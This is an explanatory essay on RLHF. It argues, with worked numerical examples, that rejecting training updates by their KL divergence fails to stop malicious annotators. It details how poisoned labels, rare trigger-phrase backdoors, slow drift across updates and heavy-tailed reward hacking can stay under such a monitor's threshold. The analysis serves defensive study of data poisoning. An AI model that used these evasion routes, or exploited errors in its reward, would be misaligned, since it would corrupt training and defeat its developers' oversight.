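# Why rejecting updates by KL divergence does not protect RLHF from malicious annotators

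## How human preferences train a model, and where malicious annotators enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons between responses. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Training on thousands of these marks makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer people picked. Developers adopted RLHF because most people can tell which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and is now part of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on text from the web.

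RLHF treats annotators' labels as correct, but some annotators may be careless, and a few may deliberately choose the worse answer. One crude defence is to use KL divergence to measure how far each new version of the model has moved, and to discard any version that has moved abnormally far. Whether this can work depends on how a single label affects the model and how much of the process an annotator can influence.

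### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the standard recipe into three steps. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions, then train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and finally adjust the first model so that the second scores its responses highly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this recipe, using about 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000 for the third.

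Suppose the prompt is "Will antibiotics cure my cold?" and the model produces two responses. Response A explains that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics act on bacteria. Response B recommends finishing a leftover packet. An annotator marks A as better, and that mark is the label. Many interfaces also ask how strongly the annotator prefers A, on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before training. The label records only that the annotator preferred A to B, not whether A is correct, so two bad responses can still produce a usable label.

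The label goes to the reward model, which is usually a copy of the instruction-following model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number, the reward. Its training rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. It is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, about 0.73 when A's reward is higher by 1, and about 0.9 when it is higher by 2.2. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}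 - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the dataset.

Suppose 100 annotators label the antibiotics pair and 90 of them pick A. If this pair were the whole dataset, the gap would settle at $\ln(90/10)$, or about 2.2. At that gap, the formula gives A a 90% chance of winning and B a 10% chance, so each label for A pushes the gap up with a force of 0.1, while each label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.9. The 90 labels for A and the 10 labels for B then each exert a total force of 9 in opposite directions, so the gap stops changing.

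If 20 of the 90 mark B instead, the split becomes 70 to 30 and the gap falls to about 0.85. Recording the worse response as the preferred one is called a label flip. Each flip removes an upward push of 0.1 and adds a downward push of 0.9, a total change of 1, and this total is the same at any other gap. It would take 41 flips to put B ahead, but 100 labels on one pair is a generous assumption. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual dataset as a list of rows, each with a prompt, the response that annotators preferred and the response they rejected. Where a pair has a single label, one flip reverses the recorded preference, and only what the reward model has learned from similar pairs can counteract it.

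### The objective and its KL term

In the third step the reward model stands in for the annotators. The language model under training, or policy, is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The developer adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

which is the expected reward of the policy's own responses, minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier model, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

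The KL penalty is used because reward models are poor stand-ins for human judgment. Bukharin and colleagues found that several leading reward models gave high scores to responses that had no punctuation or had random text in the middle. A policy trained only to maximize reward could learn to produce such responses. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the reference model as a strong baseline that carries prior knowledge and safe behaviour, and the KL term as a limit on how far preferences can move the policy from it. This rationale concerns honest data and an imperfect reward model, and the KL term does not depend on who supplied the labels.

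KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) is a non-negative measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two policies, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) writes it out as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the frequency of prompt $x$. The inner sum takes every possible response, asks by what factor its probability has changed, takes the logarithm of that factor, and weights it by how often the new policy gives the response. The outer sum averages over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

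The antibiotics prompt can supply the numbers. Pretend that A and B are the only possible responses and that the reference model gives each half the time. The objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states in one line: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. With a reward gap of 2.2 and $\beta = 1$, A becomes nine times as likely as B, so the new policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. Its divergence from the reference model is

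$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats.}$$

Doubling $\beta$ to 2 would have limited the policy to choosing A 75% of the time. With $\beta$ back at 1, the 20 flipped labels from before would have limited it to 70%, and this is how false labels affect the responses users read.

Engineers often call KL divergence a distance, but it isn't one mathematically, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the example gives 0.511 instead of 0.368. In RLHF the new policy usually comes first, and in that order the divergence rises sharply when the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model hardly ever produced. Nobody can compute the inner sum exactly for a real language model, because there are too many possible responses. Lambert describes the usual shortcut, which is to sample responses from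 the policy and average the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. The figure a developer sees is therefore an estimate that depends on the prompts sampled.

Many teams skip the reward model altogether. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the exact solution above and solves it backwards for the reward. The reward of a response turns out to equal $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a quantity that is the same for every response to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so the shared quantity cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains the policy, the reference model and the labels:

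$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Training lowers this loss directly on the preference data, as ordinary supervised learning. The policy acts as its own reward model, which is cheaper, but it also means that a flipped label acts on the policy with nothing in between. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove for a simplified class of policies that flipping one label shifts the DPO gradient (the direction in which training pushes the model) by a fixed amount, whatever state the model is in. It is the same constant swing as in the 100-annotator example. An attacker who knows the data can work out each flip's effect in advance and add the effects up.

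### Who supplies the labels

Language models now generate a good deal of preference data, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Most of them buy it from vendors, who organise the annotators. The laboratory and the vendor agree on written instructions, and the labels arrive in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. Users of chat products also provide labels when they choose the better of two responses shown side by side, or click a thumbs-up button under a single response. Some companies train on these clicks, while others use them only for evaluation.

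A developer who collects labels in either way knows little about the people behind them. The annotators form a mixed-trust pool, in which some are honest, some careless and some malicious, and the developer does not know which. Malicious annotators choose labels to make the trained model worse or to steer it. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways they can get in. They can sign up on a crowdwork site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, get hired through an outsourcing firm, bribe existing annotators, or infect a user's device with malware that submits comparisons in the user's name.

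These routes are plausible, but that doesn't show that anyone has used them against a commercial model. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned feedback for image generators, used preference data from crowdworkers, but it describes an attacker's access to that workforce as a premise of its threat model, not a verifiable fact.

### Four kinds of bad label

A label can be bad in at least four ways, and they differ in what they do to the reward model.

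Random error is the most ordinary source of wrong labels. Annotators get tired, misclick, or judge a proof they can't follow. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) attributes this noise to annotation mistakes and limited expertise, and distinguishes it from deliberate attack. Random errors don't systematically favour either response. If each of the 100 annotators had a one-in-ten chance of misclicking, the expected split on the antibiotics pair would go from 90–10 to 82–18 and the reward gap from 2.2 to about 1.5. The signal gets weaker, but on average A stays ahead as long as annotators err less than half the time.

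Honest disagreement can look much the same in the data. One annotator likes a brisk answer and another a warm one, and both have followed the instructions. Such a label is bad only for a developer who wants a single ranking. Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or as signal among the open problems of preference data. Disagreement also gives attackers cover. Wu and colleagues point out that preferences have no ground truth, so even a person who screens the labels by hand cannot reliably tell poisoned ones from unusual tastes.

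In systematic flipping, the annotator works out which response is better and deliberately marks the other one, on every subject. This shrinks all the reward gaps and, with enough flippers, reverses them. It is also fairly easy to notice, because the annotator disagrees with honest colleagues on almost every comparison.

The targeted attacker flips preference labels only on one subject, or only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase, and labels everything else honestly. Wu and colleagues describe the aim as promoting or demoting a chosen set of outcomes. One of their examples is an attacker who wants a chatbot to stop giving vaccine information when people ask about an infectious disease. *GREAT* (2025) studies a targeted attacker who acts at the annotator level and alters a small share of the preference data. This attacker targets one natural group of prompts, which in the paper's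 experiments is violent requests written in anger. The attacker wants to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally except on the targeted prompts. Because most of the attacker's labels are accurate, an overall error rate is little help in identifying them.

### What an attacker can and cannot reach

The attacker's basic power is to choose labels. Wu and colleagues let the attacker flip up to a fixed number of labels, a limit that reflects practical constraints: bribes add up, fake accounts take effort to create, and malware reaches only some users. The attacker cannot change the prompts or responses because the developer has normally fixed them before annotators compare them. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls an annotator who can change only the label arguably the most realistic case. Yang and colleagues contrast label flipping with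 data injection, in which the attacker adds new comparisons of their own design.

In practice, writing prompts and labeling replies are not always separate jobs. Some collection interfaces, including the one behind Anthropic's early RLHF work, have the annotator hold a conversation with the model and choose between two replies. Because that annotator also writes the prompts, they can put a trigger phrase into them, while an annotator who only labels has to wait for the phrase to appear.

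Attackers also differ in how much they know. Wu and colleagues consider some who have the entire dataset and know the reward model's design, and others who see only part of the data and know nothing of the design. *GREAT* assumes no knowledge of the model's internals. Attackers also have reason to limit the damage they do, since visibly ruining the model invites an investigation. Wu and colleagues therefore judge an attack's stealth by how little it lowers the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

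A malicious annotator cannot edit the policy's weights, the training code, the value of $\beta$, the reference model, or the labels of annotators outside their control. The developer holds all of these, along with every intermediate version of the policy, and can therefore measure how a batch of labels changed the model without knowing which labels are false.

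## How the KL-based rejection rule works

The rejection rule turns that measurement into a decision about each batch of labels. One round has six steps:

1. Save a copy of the last accepted policy, $\pi_t$.
2. Train on the new batch of comparisons, using a reward model or DPO. The result, $\pi'$, is the candidate update.
3. Sample several responses from $\pi'$ to each of a set of test prompts.
4. For each response, compute $\log \frac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$. The average of these values, $\hat{D}$, estimates the KL divergence.
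5. Compare $\hat{D}$ with a threshold taken from past updates, for example $\tau = m + 3s$, where $m$ is the mean of the past estimates and $s$ their standard deviation.
6. If $\hat{D} \le \tau$, accept $\pi'$ as the new policy and add $\hat{D}$ to the record. Otherwise restore the saved copy and set the batch aside.

Suppose six past updates had KL divergences of 0.040, 0.050, 0.045, 0.055, 0.060 and 0.050 nats. Their mean is 0.050 and their standard deviation is about 0.007, so the threshold is about 0.071. The rule accepts a candidate update at 0.065 and rejects one at 0.090. It can err by accepting a harmful update (a miss) or discarding a useful one (a false alarm).

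If there is a separate reward model, the developer has to roll it back along with the policy and keep the batch out of the preference dataset. Otherwise, the same labels will affect the next round.

### Older ways of limiting movement

Reinforcement learning already had several methods for limiting how far a policy moves. Their designers wanted stable training, and security was not the purpose.

The KL penalty is part of the training objective, so it affects every update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the PPO algorithm later used for InstructGPT, describes an adaptive version of the penalty. After each update, the algorithm measures the KL divergence between the old and new policies. If the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ doubles, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, $\beta$ halves. The algorithm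 keeps an oversized update and applies the stronger penalty starting with the next one.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) used a hard limit instead. In its experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, the average KL divergence from the old policy could not exceed 0.01. TRPO chooses a direction for the update, calculates the longest step that should stay within the limit, and then checks that the actual divergence does so and that the estimated reward improves. If either check fails, it shortens the step and tries again. This is called a line search, and the paper reports that without it, TRPO occasionally took steps large enough to ruin performance. TRPO can therefore still use a batch that pushes the policy too far, which the rejection rule would discard. The rejection rule also does not check the estimated reward, though a reward model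 trained on poisoned labels would make that check unreliable.

PPO replaced TRPO's hard limit with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that clipping doesn't enforce a bound on KL divergence, so many implementations also stop early when the measured divergence gets too high. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a documentation page for its Spinning Up teaching library, allows up to 80 gradient steps on each batch by default and sets the target divergence at 0.01. The stated reason for the limit is that too large a step may make the policy's performance collapse suddenly. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* stops at 1.5 times the target, but only if the user has set one. It keeps the steps already taken, including the one that crossed the limit.

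*An Empirical Investigation of Early Stopping Optimizations in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dossa, Huang et al., 2021) compared ordinary early stopping with KLE-Rollback, a more conservative variant that also undoes the step that crossed the KL limit. Both made PPO less sensitive to the number of update steps per batch. KLE-Rollback is close to the rejection rule, but it undoes one step and keeps the others.

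A closer example comes from language models. *Weak Reward Model Transforms Generative Models into Robust Causal Event Extraction Systems* (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a model that extracts causes and effects from text. Some batches produced very high KL values, after which the model's weights often went to infinity or its output was no longer recognisable as structured text. Skipping every batch with a KL value above 2 made training considerably more stable. The check measured how far a batch's outputs were from the reference model, so the batch could be skipped before it updated the model. The rule was meant to prevent numerical failure, and the result doesn't show whether it protects against malicious labels.

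### Choices that change the outcome

Two developers can apply the same six steps to the same candidate and reach opposite decisions, partly because they may measure divergence from different models. Suppose training has moved the antibiotics policy from the reference model's 50–50 split to 90–10, and a candidate update moves it back to 50–50. The candidate has erased everything the policy learned, yet its divergence is zero when measured from the reference model and 0.511 nats when measured from the previous checkpoint.

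Measuring KL divergence from the previous checkpoint has the opposite weakness, because small steps can add up to a large movement. If the policy goes from 50% to 90% in four steps of ten percentage points, the divergences of the steps are about 0.020, 0.022, 0.026 and 0.037 nats. The final policy is 0.368 nats from where it started, more than three times the sum of the steps. A developer can run both checks but must then set two thresholds.

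Divergence from the reference model also tends to grow during successful training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 3 to 10 nats as a healthy range, and treats a slow increase as fine and a sudden spike as a problem. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system for reasoning models, drops the KL penalty because such models can move far from their starting point during training. A fixed limit on total distance could eventually reject every update to a model like that. Divergence can also rise too far and then fall as training settles, as it did with standard RLHF in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). The paper warns that an early-stopping rule may then trigger too soon, and a developer who measured a candidate halfway through training would run the same risk.

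Published thresholds are hard to compare because they use different units. The PPO and TRPO figures are averages per action, which for a language model usually means per token. KL divergence adds up along a response, so 0.01 nats per token over 300 tokens comes to 3 nats for the whole response.

The measured divergence also depends on the test prompts, because it is an average over them. An update that changes only the model's medical answers will barely raise the divergence on a test set of coding questions. Even if the set includes medical questions, averaging can hide a large change on a few of them.

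The theory behind TRPO limits the largest divergence in any situation, but Schulman and colleagues limited the average instead because the original problem had too many constraints to be practical. They could test the maximum only on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, where learning was somewhat slower but the overall effect was similar. This is reasonable evidence for using the average when nobody is trying to exploit it. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) gives some reason to doubt the average even then. A stopping rule based on how much the probabilities of individual sampled actions had changed consistently did better than KL thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05, possibly because it spread the changes more evenly.

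The estimate is also noisy, especially for small updates. If the antibiotics policy moves from 50–50 to 60–40, the true divergence is 0.020 nats, but each sampled response contributes either +0.18 or −0.22. With 100 responses, the typical error is about 0.020, as large as the divergence itself. Reducing it to 0.002 takes about 10,000 responses. Stable-Baselines3 uses a less noisy formula, averaging $(\rho - 1) - \ln \rho$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a sampled action. This quantity is never negative, and in the antibiotics example the error with 100 responses falls below 0.001. Real responses vary far more than in this two-answer example, so a developer would need to measure the noise by repeating the test on the same candidate.

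Taking more samples does not correct for poorly chosen prompts. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes that a KL value measured on a batch does not by itself establish the divergence over the whole population of inputs. The paper instead bases its guarantee on a limit on how far the policy's parameters move.

The threshold of three standard deviations above the mean is a convention from quality control. If past divergences followed a normal distribution with a known mean and spread, an ordinary update would exceed the threshold about once in 740 times. But KL divergences can't be negative, and a few large values can stretch the upper tail, so their distribution may not be normal. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, we can guarantee only that no more than one in ten ordinary updates will reach the threshold.

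A record of only six weekly batches gives a rough estimate of the mean and a rougher one of the standard deviation, and some of those batches may already contain malicious labels. The developer must also leave the candidate out of the calculation, because an extreme value raises both the mean and the standard deviation of a set that includes it. In a set of ten or fewer numbers, no value can be more than three standard deviations above the mean, however extreme it is.

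Experiments with PPO show how much the choice of KL threshold can matter. *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026) trained a simulated robot called Ant and obtained a score of 2142 with a threshold of 0.02, but only 823 at 0.04 and 406 at 0.08. *Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation* (2023) found that learning suffered both when a low threshold ended updates too early and when a high one let the policy move too far. The best setting may also depend on how much data goes into an update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a scaling law between the threshold of its own early-stopping rule and the number of batches collected. If something similar holds for RLHF, a developer shouldn't judge a batch of 10,000 comparisons by KL values recorded from batches of 2,000. All these thresholds controlled the size of training steps in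 simulated control tasks, so the results can't be used to set a threshold for separating honest from malicious feedback.

### Why it is a brute-force defence

The rejection rule reduces a whole batch to one number, which measures the size of the change. The developer cannot tell from it which labels caused the change, who supplied them, or whether the new responses are better. If 50 annotators contributed to a rejected batch, the developer discards the work of all 50.

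A high KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean that the labels were at fault. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists four causes of a sudden rise in KL divergence, none of which involves an attacker: a learning rate that is too high, a policy that exploits the reward model, a policy that has collapsed onto one response template, and an unlucky batch with extreme values. Each has its own remedy, such as a lower learning rate or a larger $\beta$. A developer who only rolls back the update and moves on to the next batch may run into the same problem again.

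Other defences examine the contributions themselves. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies training in which several computers share the responses their models generate, and some of the computers are malicious. Its defences check each response by computing how probable it is under an honest model or by asking another language model to judge it. The paper also describes earlier work on federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send in their updates. Defenders compare these updates for similarity to filter out suspicious ones, or clip them to reduce their influence. They can trace a suspicious update to the participant who sent it, but a candidate update in RLHF usually mixes the labels of many annotators, so rejecting it does not reveal which of them was malicious.

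Because the rule is crude, the developer needs no trusted labels, no history for each annotator and no theory of what the attacker wants. The check works with a reward model or with DPO, and it takes little more compute than generating and scoring some responses. It will also catch accidents unrelated to annotators, which is a good reason to monitor KL divergence anyway.

As a defence against malicious annotators, however, the rule needs three premises:

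1. **Malicious feedback moves the model unusually far.** This is plausible when attackers control much of a batch and reverse preferences that the model has already learned. It is much less plausible for an attacker who changes a few labels on one subject.
2. **Honest feedback does not.** Honest batches have to resemble the past ones closely enough to stay under the threshold, even when the developer introduces a new subject or new instructions, or has a serious fault to correct.
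3. **Discarding an update leaves the training better off.** The harm avoided has to outweigh the honest labels lost, and the restored checkpoint has to be worth keeping. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, make a related point about the KL penalty, which can produce a good policy from a flawed reward when the reference policy already performs well enough. Rolling back likewise offers little protection if earlier batches have already damaged the checkpoint.

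## Why a harmful update can have an ordinary KL divergence

Malicious feedback often does not move the model unusually far, contrary to the rejection rule's first premise. A flipped label mainly changes which response gains probability, so an update towards bad answers can be as small as an update towards good ones, or smaller.

### The same distance in the wrong direction

Recall that the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. For a fixed prompt, a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

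$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\ln \pi(y)$ gives $\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and exponentiating gives the formula. Training therefore reweights the reference model's probabilities in favour of outputs with high reward.

The next step is to find the KL divergence of this solution. Let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all responses, which is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the solution into the definition of KL divergence gives

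$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\beta} - \ln Z.$$

Expanding both terms in powers of $1/\beta$ makes the average reward cancel, and leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta^2} + \frac{\kappa_3(r)}{3\beta^3}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward over the reference model's responses, and $\kappa_3(r)$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean reward. $\kappa_3(r)$ is positive when a few responses score far above the rest and negative when a few score far below. The approximation works when rewards vary little compared with $\beta$.

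If annotators reversed every preference, the reward would change from $r$ to $-r$. Its variance would stay the same, because squaring removes the sign, so the honest reward and its opposite would produce the same KL divergence to second order. Only the smaller third-order term would change sign.

The direction of an update does depend on the sign of the reward difference between samples. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when the reference model gives two samples equal probability, the learned reward alone determines which one the trained model favours. If the worse sample gets the higher reward, the trained model will produce it more often than the better one.

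This example uses the antibiotics prompt with invented numbers. The reference model gives the good response A half the time and the bad response B the other half, $\beta$ is 1, and honest annotators prefer A in 80% of comparisons. An attacker then flips some fraction of all the labels. With these settings, the trained policy gives A exactly as often as the labels favour it.

| Labels flipped | Probability of the better response | KL divergence (nats) |
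|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.193 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.029 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.029 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.193 |

The fully honest and fully reversed batches have exactly the same KL divergence, 0.193, because the reference model gives A and B the same probability. The second-order formula gives 0.240 because these rewards are a little large for the approximation.

The rule does worse in the middle rows, where only some of the labels are flipped. Partial poisoning lowers the divergence because false labels cancel honest ones, leaving the reward model with a weaker preference in either direction. Flipping 70% of a batch's labels makes the bad response the more common one, yet the divergence is less than a sixth of the honest batch's. A developer using a threshold of 0.1 nats would accept that update and reject the honest one. At 50%, the labels carry no information, so the policy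 doesn't change and the divergence is zero.

### When reversed labels do stand out

The equal split favours the attacker. A language model usually has some competence before RLHF begins, so suppose the reference model already gives A 80% of the time. With the same reward gap, honest labels raise this to about 94%, which is a KL divergence of 0.081 nats from the reference model. Fully reversed labels lower it to 50%, a divergence of 0.223 nats, almost three times as much.

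The third-order term accounts for most of this difference. A policy that is already good has much more room to get worse than to improve. Under the reference model, high-reward responses are now common and low-reward ones rare, so $\kappa_3$ is negative for the honest reward and positive for the reversed one. The formula gives about 0.07 nats for the honest reward and 0.24 for the reversed one, close to the exact figures.

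The rule therefore provides some signal, at least against an attacker who flips every label, but much less against one who flips fewer. With 70% of the labels flipped, the probability of A falls from 80% to 71%, and the KL divergence is only 0.023 nats. The attacker could flip about 84% of the labels before the KL divergence exceeded that of an entirely honest batch.

The rule does better still on a subject where the policy has finished learning. Suppose earlier honest rounds raised the policy's probability of A from 50% to 80%, and another honest batch would leave it there, with zero divergence from the previous checkpoint. If 30% of the labels in the new batch are flipped and training follows that batch alone, the probability of A falls to 62% and the divergence is 0.086 nats. Flipping every label would give 0.832 nats. With the threshold of 0.071 from the earlier example of six past updates,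 the rule would reject both updates. It would accept the update if the attacker flipped only 10% of the labels, because the divergence would be about 0.011 nats.

These figures assume the test set contains only the antibiotics question. In practice, a developer averages the KL divergence over many subjects, and the honest changes on the other subjects determine what average looks normal.

### Large changes on rare prompts

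A targeted attacker can exploit that average. Suppose a trigger phrase occurs in 0.1% of prompts, and on those prompts the update has a KL divergence of 5 nats. That is enough to make the policy almost always give a response that it used to give about once in 150 attempts, but it adds only $0.001 \times 5 = 0.005$ nats to the average.

The six past updates had a mean KL divergence of 0.050 nats. If the honest labels in the batch produce a change of that size, the trigger raises the total to 0.055, below the threshold of 0.071. The divergence on the triggered prompts could reach about 21 nats before the update hit the threshold, which could turn a response the model gave once in a billion attempts into its standard answer.

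The measured divergence reaches even 0.005 only if the developer's test prompts contain the trigger as often as real prompts do. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no triggered prompt. If the attacker invented the trigger phrase, the test set may not contain it, however large it is, and the trigger then adds nothing to the measured divergence. A developer who also inspects the largest changes on individual prompts would notice a jump of 5 nats, but only if the test set contains a triggered prompt.

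The divergence an attack causes also depends on what the attacker wants the model to write. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calculates the divergence for a policy that gives one particular response with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise behaves like the reference model. If the reference model gives that response with a much smaller probability $q$, the divergence is roughly $\alpha \ln(\alpha/q)$.

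Training a model to produce gibberish can add a lot of KL divergence. Kwa and his co-authors searched for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B scored highly, and the best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2. Producing it just 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A fluent piece of bad advice adds far less. If the model already gives it once in 10,000 responses, raising that to 1% adds about 0.04 nats. Malicious annotators choose between responses that the model wrote itself, so the responses they promote tend to add little KL divergence.

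### Slow drift

When KL divergence is measured from the previous checkpoint, an attacker can keep each update's divergence low by spreading the damage over many updates. KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and can't go below zero, so it rises slowly at first as they separate. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives this formally, showing that the first-order term vanishes and that, for small steps, the divergence grows with the square of the step size. If an attacker divides a change into ten equal steps, each step has about a hundredth of the divergence of the whole change made at once.

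In the 50–50 example, moving the policy from 50% good responses to 20% in a single update gives a KL divergence of 0.193 nats. If ten updates make the same change, each lowering the log-odds of a good response by the same amount, each one diverges from the previous checkpoint by between about 0.0016 and 0.0024 nats. The developer who set a threshold of 0.071 would accept all ten, and would probably have trouble telling them from sampling noise.

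Measuring KL divergence from the original reference model gives the full 0.193 nats after the last step. Ten honest steps from 50% to 80% give the same total, so this measurement can't distinguish them from the harmful ones.

If the developer makes the latest policy the new reference model after each round, a stronger KL penalty slows the drift but doesn't stop it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) observes that $k$ rounds with such resets should reach the same optimum as one round with the penalty divided by $k$. Each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant, so ten rounds multiply it by $e^{10r/\beta}$. In the paper's experiments, the reward model's scores after 1,200 steps roughly fitted this prediction. The true reward was higher with resets than without, which the argument doesn't explain. The prediction is about the reward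 model's scores, which malicious labels corrupt.

Even with slow drift, the attacker has to control many of the labels. To push the policy from 50% downwards, each batch has to favour B, if only slightly. Honest annotators favour A 80% of the time, so the attacker has to flip about 56% of the labels on that subject in every round. Doing this across a whole dataset would take an enormous operation, but a few people could be enough on a narrow subject with a few dozen labels a week. By this arithmetic, the KL check won't detect them, but that doesn't mean they can get control of that many labels.

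### Extreme rewards at almost no KL cost

The examples so far used modest rewards. Kwa et al. asked more generally whether staying close to the reference model guarantees a good result when the learned reward is partly wrong. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the response's true utility and $X$ is the error. Their answer depends on how often the error is extreme.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Wealth is a common example, since a few people own thousands of times the average. Height is light-tailed, and nobody is twice as tall as average.

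The first theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* says that if rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed, some other distribution has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The proof constructs such a distribution:

1. Choose a very high reward $t$.
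2. Raise the total probability of all responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, and scale down the rest to compensate.
3. The average reward rises by about $c$ or more, because a probability of $c/t$ multiplies a reward of at least $t$.
4. The KL divergence is at most about $\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{1}{P(r > t)}$. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so this goes to zero as $t$ increases.

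Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and set $c = 1$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the policy gives a response with a reward above 1,000 once in 1,000 attempts. Its average reward rises by more than 1, and its KL divergence is about 0.013 nats. With $t$ at a million, the same gain requires less than 0.00003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of $e^{-t}$, this construction would have a KL divergence of about 1 nat however large $t$ was.

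The result also applies to language models, because they generate text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. When the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, a policy can get a very high reward with a KL divergence near zero, while its true utility is no higher than the reference model's.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that whether training produces one depends on how it proceeds. They think a limit on KL divergence would probably lead to such a policy when errors are heavy-tailed. Once the reward is large, a policy at the limit gains more by making its few exploitative responses more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good. The rejection rule imposes a KL limit on every update.

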